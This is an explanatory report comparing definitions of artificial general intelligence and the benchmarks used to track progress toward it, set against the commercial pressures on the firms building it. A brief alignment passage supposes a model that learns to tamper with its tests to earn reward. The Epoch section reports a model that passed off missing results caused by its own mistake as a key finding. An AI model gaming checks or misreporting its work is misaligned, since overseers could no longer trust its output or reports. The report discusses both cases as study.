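# How Artificial General Intelligence Is Defined, and the Risks of Its Development by Profit-Driven Firms

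## What artificial general intelligence means and who is building it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks. Almost everyone who uses the term would accept that definition, but they disagree about which tasks count, which humans to compare the system with, and what test would show that it had succeeded. Two informed people can therefore look at the same system and disagree about whether it is AGI. The science journalist George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties. A small number of companies, nearly all of them for-profit, now spend tens of billions of dollars a year trying to build it.

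### Narrow and general AI

The word "general" distinguishes artificial general intelligence from narrow AI, which is built for one task. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was narrow AI. A strong human player can also learn draughts in an afternoon, write a letter and dispute the rent, but Deep Blue could only take a chess position and return a move. Its strength at chess was no guide to its ability at other tasks.

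Early AI researchers assumed that because chess takes general intelligence in a human, it would take the same in a machine. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collects some of their predictions in *What is AGI?*, a post written when AGI still looked decades away. Allen Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed that there might be a method for playing chess as unlike human thought as the wheel is unlike the leg, but they saw none in sight. As late as 1976, the mathematician I. J. Good still thought a grandmaster-strength program would bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close.

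MIRI does not consider a system general if it merely combines the best chess program, the best translation program, the best route planner and a few hundred others. It calls such a system a "Kludge AI". The system would be superhuman at a few things and terrible at most, and it could not necessarily apply what it had learned in one field to another or handle a problem its builders had not foreseen. On this view, a general system must be able to learn new skills itself, however many it starts with.

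Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, blur the line between narrow and general AI. They are first trained on one narrow task, predicting the next word in a passage of text. But people write about everything, so a system that predicts their writing well has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that the things a user can ask of such a model become "open-ended", and he counts even the early, barely articulate models as general. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman but narrow. If he is right, a system can rank high on breadth and low on level of ability, or the reverse.

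### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks, but few people in AI noticed. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in almost any operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

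The term spread from a different source. Around 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Such ambitions were unfashionable at the time; Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people thought "you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines. The editors' working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he knew this was too controversial, presumably because it implied that other AI was not real. He emailed friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel did not love the name but preferred it to the alternatives.

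One alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil already used for roughly the same idea. Goertzel and Pennachin objected that its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems like Deep Blue. They also objected that philosophers already used the phrase differently. In John Searle's work, "strong AI" is, in Goertzel's summary, the view that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The editors wanted a name for an ability and did not want to enter that debate. Another attraction of "general" was that it recalled the *g* factor, psychologists' name for whatever makes people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

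Accounts of the dates differ slightly. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates his suggestion to 2001 and the book to 2007, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so" for the suggestion and 2005 for the book. According to both accounts, Legg did not know of Gubrud's article.

The two early definitions differ on whether to measure AGI against humans, and people still disagree about this. Gubrud measured it against the human brain and the jobs that need one. The passage that Burnell and colleagues quote from the book instead requires a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied and complex problems, and the ability to learn to solve new problems that the system did not know about when it was created. A machine could meet this second definition and still fall well short of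 Gubrud's. Goertzel himself has doubts about the term "artificial general intelligence". He points out that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a wholly clear idea of what intelligence is.

### Terms that people confuse with AGI

Human-level AI describes how capable a system is but not how broad its abilities are, though many writers, including MIRI, use the term as a synonym for AGI. Transformative AI is AI with very large effects on society, however its abilities compare with a person's. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, uses the phrase in a regulatory filing quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Goertzel and other pioneers expected it to follow AGI because they saw nothing special about the human level. Machine consciousness concerns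 whether a system has experiences, which tests of task performance do not address.

Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence or consciousness. As a result, two people may agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. One might say it isn't because it feels nothing, while the other says it is because it can do most office work.

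### Who is building it

Frontier labs are organisations that train AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. Their legal forms matter later in this report. What the law requires of a company's directors is a separate question from whether the public can buy its shares.

Google, which makes the Gemini models, and Meta, which owns Facebook, are conventional publicly traded businesses. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX went public in June 2026. Its AI division, which includes the Grok models, is now called "Super Intelligence" and brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, more than SpaceX's satellite internet business (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*).

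Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which prospective investors received, Delaware law requires the company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. ABC News noted that the few other listed public benefit corporations, which include an eyewear company and an insurer, are far smaller.

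OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the same legal form but remains private. It began in 2015 as a non-profit and became a public benefit corporation in 2025, though a non-profit still technically controls it (O'Brien, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff in August that it would go public in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). By 1 December, it was expected to do so in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

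In China, Alibaba has long been a listed company, and the younger firms MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek and Moonshot began as private start-ups. Two smaller organisations often come up in arguments about safety. Safe Superintelligence started in 2024 as a private company with no product to sell, and LawZero started in 2025 as a non-profit that works on safer designs. Non-profits with no commercial arm are rare in this field, and none trains frontier models.

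These companies compete, but they also invest in and supply one another. SpaceX leases computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Anthropic (2026) announced that seven technology companies, including Google and Microsoft, together bought about $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside its initial public offering.

### Why it takes so much capital

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, compares the output with what it should have been, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Specialised chips do this arithmetic in large data centres. Developers have found that larger networks trained with more data and more arithmetic are generally more capable, so a lab that wants to stay at the front needs more chips each year.

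Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending is for running Claude for customers rather than for training. Most of the cost of a data centre comes up front. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs $38 billion before it opens and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

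The training run that produces a finished model is only a small part of the cost of developing it. Researchers first test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of it went on the final runs of released models. They put the share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that watches the leader closely might repeat the result for much less, which would make an expensive lead hard to keep. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable given that they had figures for only three companies.

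In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that research staff account for 29–49% of the cost of developing frontier models, hardware for 47–67% and energy for only a few per cent. It also forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, too much for all but the best-funded organisations.

Few donors can pay on this scale, but investors can. O'Brien reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a stock market listing the "most likely path" for his company, given its size and need for capital. Anthropic's listing and the accompanying private sale raised about $119.5 billion before fees, nearly all of it for the company. That covers only part of what Anthropic has promised to spend. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's filing as showing roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power.

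### Alignment and externalities

Two ideas, one from AI research and one from economics, run through the debate about whether this is a safe arrangement.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write a modern model's behaviour line by line. They reward some outputs during training, which pushes the model toward whatever earns the reward. A developer who rewards a model each time its code passes a set of tests may get a model that writes good code, or one that has learned to tamper with the tests. Making the model more capable does not solve this problem, and can make the tampering harder to spot. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will tend to do. Their measure of progress toward AGI, like most definitions of the term, covers only what a system can do. A system could therefore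 meet most definitions of AGI and still be badly aligned.

An externality is a cost that someone's decision imposes on other people. A factory that empties its waste into a river saves money on disposal, and the towns downstream pay for the pollution. An AI company can create a similar problem. If it releases a model before finishing the safety tests, it keeps whatever it earns by being early. But if the model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital's computers, much of the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. This can happen even if the company's managers mean no harm, because they may give more weight to the costs that appear in their own accounts.

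The remaining questions are what should count as AGI and whether it is dangerous for firms competing for profit to develop it. The answer to the first affects what evidence is available for the second. People who think AGI arrived with the first good language models can look at how companies have behaved since then, while those who think it is still to come have to reason from theory, experiments and the conduct of firms that have not yet built it.

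## Defining AGI by the work a machine can do

The most direct way to find out whether a system is AGI is to give it work and judge the results. Someone who defines AGI by performance can ignore how the machine reaches its answers, but must still decide which tasks to give it and how well it must do them.

### Four definitions

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". A machine passes the Turing test if a human judge cannot tell its messages from a person's. Nilsson instead argued that systems with true human-level intelligence "should be able to perform the tasks for which humans get paid", as quoted by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. He would have measured progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His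 test is practical because employers already judge whether work is good enough to pay for. The Turing test has no comparable standard, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, object that in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". The same definition later appeared in the company's contract with Microsoft. It requires less breadth than Nilsson's definition, since it covers only "most" work, but it sets a higher standard, since the machine must outperform people rather than do an acceptable job. It also requires autonomy, so even a brilliant system would not qualify if a person had to approve every step.

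Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". This definition includes unpaid tasks, such as comforting a friend or following the plot of a novel, but excludes physical work such as bricklaying.

Morris and colleagues, most of them also at Google DeepMind, thought AGI should be defined by levels rather than a single threshold. They modelled this on the standard levels of driving automation, which let engineers and regulators discuss a car that steers itself on motorways without arguing over whether it is "self-driving". Their scheme rates a system on breadth, the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard, and depth, how its work compares with people's. The chess computer Deep Blue had great depth but almost no breadth. The levels of depth for a general system are as follows.

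| Level | Minimum performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

Level 0 covers systems that involve no AI, such as calculators. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated those models Emerging AGI overall.

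Autonomy has a separate scale, which runs from AI as a tool, through consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as an independent agent. Separating it makes sense because the people using a system choose how much freedom to give it. A hospital might have a model that diagnoses better than its doctors and still use it only for second opinions. The model would keep its rating under the Levels scheme, but people could disagree about whether it meets OpenAI's requirement that AGI be "highly autonomous".

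Morris and colleagues also used their levels to classify other people's definitions. Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models were already AGI in 2023 fits Level 1. Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, fits Level 2. They put OpenAI's definition at Level 4.

### Physical work, and the choice of humans

A system that could do every office job in a city but could not unblock a drain would meet Hassabis's definition. It would fail Nilsson's test, because plumbing is a paid job. The wording of OpenAI's charter seems to cover plumbing too, though Morris and colleagues suspect that OpenAI does not intend this, since it closed its robotics division in 2021. The closure is weak evidence, because a company may give up on robots simply because they are hard to build. "Economically valuable work" would also be an odd phrase for desk work alone. In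 Morris and colleagues' own scheme, physical skill makes a system more general but is not required, though they allow that a machine might need a body to learn some of the knowledge that thinking requires.

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak took the opposite approach with his "coffee test", which requires a machine to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Most adults could pass it, but a model that writes good legal briefs could not attempt it without a robot to control.

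Which humans the machine is compared with matters just as much. The median adult cannot translate Japanese, so even a poor translation program outperforms them. Morris and colleagues therefore compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. They would judge its English prose against people who are literate and fluent in English. OpenAI says only "humans". Hassabis's phrase could mean the tasks a typical person can do, or everything that any human can do, in which case the machine would have to match both the best living mathematician and the best living novelist.

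Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such choices "hidden parameters" and adds the conditions of access and effort, which are easy to forget. A lawyer with a week and a library is much harder for a machine to match than the same lawyer with an hour and no internet.

### One system or many, and how reliable

No person can do most jobs. A surgeon would make a bad air traffic controller, so an economy employs both. In the same way, a large enough collection of specialised programs might together meet the definitions of Nilsson and OpenAI, which both refer to "systems" in the plural. This could include the "Kludge AI" that MIRI refuses to call general. Morris and colleagues rule this out by rating each system separately. They also expect a general system to learn new skills and to ask a human for help when needed.

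Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that specialized systems will still outperform general ones because computing power is finite, and a system that uses all of it on a few tasks will beat one that spreads it over many. They want the field to stop aiming at generality. Their argument is a good reason to expect the best chess player to be a chess program. It is a weaker reason to think a generalist cannot be good enough to hire, since employers regularly hire good-enough generalists.

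None of the four definitions specifies how often a system may fail. Morris and colleagues do say that a model that writes code but is "not reliably correct" has not yet reached the required performance, but their percentiles rank the quality of work and don't set an acceptable failure rate. This omission can make a large difference to whether a system qualifies. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, describes 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably. A researcher asking what the model was capable of might count all 14, but a manager deciding what to give it without supervision would be safer counting only the four.

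### Why "most" can give two verdicts

Suppose an economy consists of 100 tasks, each of which takes up a million hours of labour a year. Seventy of the tasks pay $20 an hour and thirty pay $70. (All these numbers are invented.) The yearly wage bill is then

70 × $20 million + 30 × $70 million = $1.4 billion + $2.1 billion = $3.5 billion.

Suppose someone builds a system that outperforms people at all seventy of the cheaper tasks but none of the more expensive ones. It does 70% of the tasks, but those tasks account for only $1.4 billion of the $3.5 billion in wages, or 40%. The system is AGI if "most economically valuable work" means most of the work that has economic value, but not if it means the work that makes up most of the value.

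Nilsson's measure counts the jobs a machine can do in full. If every worker in this economy spends part of the week on at least one of the thirty harder tasks, the system cannot do any whole job and scores zero.

Wages also change once machines compete with people. Suppose employers use the system for the seventy tasks at $1 an hour and everything else stays the same. Those tasks now cost $70 million a year, about 3% of the new total. The system's share of the economy, measured by what employers pay, has fallen from 40% to 3%, although it can do exactly what it could before. Anyone who weights tasks by wages therefore has to say which year's wages to use. The wages paid before the system arrived seem the fairer choice, since otherwise its success would lower its measured share.

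How well a benchmark measures progress toward AGI depends on which tasks its designers choose. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from the research firm SemiAnalysis with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. Kan and colleagues left out government and real estate because they expect AI to matter less there, and they think it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 19.3%. Their choice of tasks is sensible for tracking the strongest models, because a test on which every model does well cannot tell them apart. But the test is close to useless for deciding whether a machine can do most of an economy's work, because it samples the hard tasks and skips many of the easy ones.

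Some models lost marks on GDPx because safety filters stopped them from attempting tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Morris and colleagues would not count this against a system. They want to rate what a machine could do, and they object to economic definitions partly because a capable system may earn nothing for legal or social reasons. Aguilera Briones finds that economic definitions cannot be used to judge present systems without evidence that machines are replacing labour. Realistic trials on paid work offer a compromise, since they show whether a machine could replace a worker before anyone has lost a job.

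### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person needs. It explains the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

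In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) describes the curve by two numbers, the horizon *h* and a slope. One can write it as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *p* is the predicted chance of success and *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction *t*/*h* is 1 and *p* is exactly one half, whatever the slope.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

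A horizon of 27 hours describes the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean that the model can work alone for 27 hours. The model usually finishes much faster than a person would. The horizon also doesn't imply that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 27-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, did on tasks of roughly that length. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

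The horizon also shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises above 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter than those at 50%. If that ratio held for a model with a 27-hour horizon, its 80% horizon would be about five and a half hours. Putting the ratio into the formula gives a *k* of about 0.86, which implies a horizon of about two hours at 90% success and about eight minutes at 99%. The last figure depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take very many short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Still, a company that can tolerate only one failure in a hundred should not plan around the 27-hour figure.

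Failures matter less when they are easy to spot. When a model writes a program that can be checked with tests, the user can rerun the model until the program passes, so even a 50% success rate is valuable. A wrong tax opinion can look the same as a right one, so a person has to check every opinion, which may take nearly as long as writing it.

The horizons are also rough, and any one model's horizon is less well established than the speed of improvement. Opus 4.6's estimate of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's older set of tasks contained few that were long enough to be difficult for it. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version,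 but the horizons were less stable. Counting the attempts in which people failed, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For defining AGI, the choice of tasks is a more serious limit than the error bars. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who knows the code would need less time. The tasks are mostly software work with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR says a long horizon does not show that AI can automate whole jobs, most of which involve other people and goals that no program can score. Models performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

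The November update included some of this messier work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap is not fixed.

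Cotra also questions whether long tasks are hard in the way the measure implies. Five people can't usefully split the debugging of one error, but a year-long software project nearly always breaks down into pieces that take days or weeks. If completing such pieces were enough, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. She thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it works even partly, a system could become able to do most software work well before its measured horizon reached the length of a typical project.

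### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tried something closer to Nilsson's test by giving models the work of its own employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that the staff do regularly, such as designing a graphic, analysing data and planning a research project. The model has to gather background information and use tools. Each task has a rubric listing the points on which Epoch would judge an employee's work, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

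In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported on six models in November, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. None met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%, though the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

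Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every piece of work in the October round if a person had submitted it, so a score of 65% does not mean that two-thirds of the job is done. The models may also have earned their points on the easier items. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, a mistake that would have been easy to fix if noticed, and then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

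In the November round, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This last weakness is directly relevant to the "highly autonomous" requirement in OpenAI's definition, because a system that cannot recognise better work is a poor judge of when its own is finished.

These failures may overstate the models' limits. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable one on the first try most of the time, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If testers remove the tasks that models pass, a result of "none passed" partly reflects how they chose the tasks. Epoch is also a single research organisation with demanding standards. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre but fell short of what Epoch expects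 from an employee.

### Where the systems of 2026 fall

Today's models are not AGI by the employment test. They cannot do the physical jobs and, according to Epoch's evidence, cannot yet do some of the desk jobs unsupervised. They also fall short of Hassabis's "pretty much any cognitive task", though less clearly, because "pretty much" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. OpenAI's definition is harder to apply. Models may well outperform people at most self-contained programming tasks, but programming is one of hundreds of occupations, and neither METR nor Epoch has sampled the rest.

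Level 2 ("Competent") of the Levels scheme is the most borderline case, because it requires a machine only to match a median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. In METR's results, models meet that standard in coding. Epoch's results do not rule out that they meet it elsewhere, since the staff of a specialised research group are probably well above the median in the skills involved. The best models of late 2026 therefore seem to have passed "Emerging" and to have a reasonable but unproven claim to be "Competent". Settling the matter would require testing both the models and a sample of skilled adults on a representative list of cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues acknowledged that their levels needed such a benchmark but did not supply one. When Google DeepMind returned to the problem in 2026, Burnell and colleagues started from a list of human mental abilities instead of a list of jobs.

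## Defining AGI by mental abilities and the speed of learning

Nobody can test a machine on every job in an economy. But if all those jobs depend on a few mental abilities, a tester could measure those abilities and predict how the machine would do at work it has never tried. Psychologists have tested people this way for more than a century. Other researchers think a mind is general because it quickly learns abilities it lacks, which a list of abilities doesn't capture.

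### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". The standard is the abilities of one educated person, not the combined skills of all educated people, and it excludes physical skill. The paper's 33 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind today's models, and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of those models.

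Hendrycks and colleagues turn the phrase into a score using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of intelligence behind most modern IQ tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and seeing which scores rose and fell together. People who are good at one spatial puzzle tend to be good at others, which suggests that the puzzles draw on a common ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt ten broad abilities and make each worth a tenth of the total score.

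| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
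| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Anyone can try the tasks on a model by hand. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and for working out what other people know, such as whether a shopper could tell that the crisps in a closed can had gone mouldy. It got no marks for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated sorting rule when told only which choices were right. Both models scored zero on all of long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling the end of a draft novel that the user shared the day before. They also scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

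Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the ten abilities equally, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Within those abilities, keeping a musical beat and planning each count for 1% of the total, though most employers hiring for planning would weight the two differently.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging the scores because a system can then make up for complete failure in one ability by doing well in others. Fourati thinks general intelligence requires at least adequate ability in everything essential.

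As percentages of the maximum, GPT-5's ten scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. Their arithmetic mean is 570 / 10 = 57. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one score is zero, regardless of the other nine.

Both means belong to a family,

*M* = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*),

where the *s* values are the ten scores and *p* sets how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, and as *p* approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 and gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

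Fourati's table lists GPT-5's geometric mean as 16% because the calculation replaces any zero with one in a million. With one in a trillion, the result would have been about 4%. The 16% therefore depends more on the choice of substitute than on GPT-5's abilities, and the correct geometric mean is zero.

The objection is a good one, because someone who forgot every working day by the next morning would struggle in most jobs, however good they were at mathematics. But the geometric mean overcorrects. If GPT-5's memory score rose from 0 to 1 out of 100, its geometric mean would jump from 0 to about 39%, while a further rise to 30 would bring it only to 54%. It is hard to believe that the first point of improvement matters more than the next 29. Fourati also notes that the 24% figure is close to GPT-5's results on a hard set of reasoning puzzles, between 10% and 18%. This is weak support, since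 percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance.

The choice of mean affects how far a system appears to be from AGI but not what would count as AGI on this definition, because every mean in the family reaches 100% only when all ten scores do. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

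### Do human tests measure the same thing in machines?

Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory describes which mental abilities go together in people, but they may not go together in the same way in machines. An employer can learn something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test because people with larger vocabularies tend to reason better. A dictionary contains all the answers to the same test but cannot reason. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) points out that some intelligence tests include memory and arithmetic questions that are trivial for any computer.

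Human tests also assume that the person taking them has not practised. François Chollet, an AI researcher, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that this is hard to ensure for machines. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY could solve geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests, but only because its programmer had worked out a method and coded it. A modern language model's training data may include thousands of similar puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to detect this, which works better for memorised answers than for heavy practice on the same type of puzzle.

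A model can also pass a test in a way the tester did not intend. Developers make up for missing long-term memory by putting a whole project's documents into the model's context window, the text it can consider at one time, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say that long contexts take a lot of computation and fail on work that takes weeks, though a user with a one-day task may reasonably not care. If the testers have set the model up properly, a low score is often easier to interpret than a high one, because a model that cannot remember yesterday's instructions has a practical problem whatever psychologists call the missing ability.

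### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

To deal with some of these difficulties, Burnell and colleagues list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-restraint. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition. Mathematics has no category of its own, and they would measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

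Burnell and colleagues would give a system private tasks it could not have seen before, have an outside party check the results, and set the same tasks for a large sample of people, representative of adults with at least a secondary education. Each system would then get a percentile for each faculty. They complain that earlier efforts, including the ten-ability score, lack robust comparisons with people. Their method would also avoid the problem with a single total score, because it reports a profile of percentiles across the faculties.

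Using a profile to decide what counts as AGI still requires a pass mark. Burnell and colleagues discuss one possible standard, under which a system must beat the median person on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would meet it. They are related in people, so the true share would be larger, but most people would probably still fail. A machine could therefore fall short of this standard and be as broadly able as a typical adult.

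Burnell and colleagues applied the framework only to hypothetical systems. They say they could not yet produce a complete profile of a real system because good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They favour testing the whole product, including its tools, since that is what people will use, but admit that a history test then measures the system's ability to search the internet. They would partly solve this by giving the human participants the same tools.

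### A formula for universal intelligence

Shane Legg helped write DeepMind's framework, but nearly twenty years earlier he and Marcus Hutter had tried to define machine intelligence without using humans as the standard. From existing definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, they drew the idea that intelligence is an ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote it as

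Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(μ, π), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*.

The symbols have the following meanings.

- π is the agent, meaning whatever is taking the test, such as a program, a dog or a person.
- μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. A game of chess is one example.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward is never more than 1.
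- *V*(μ, π) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

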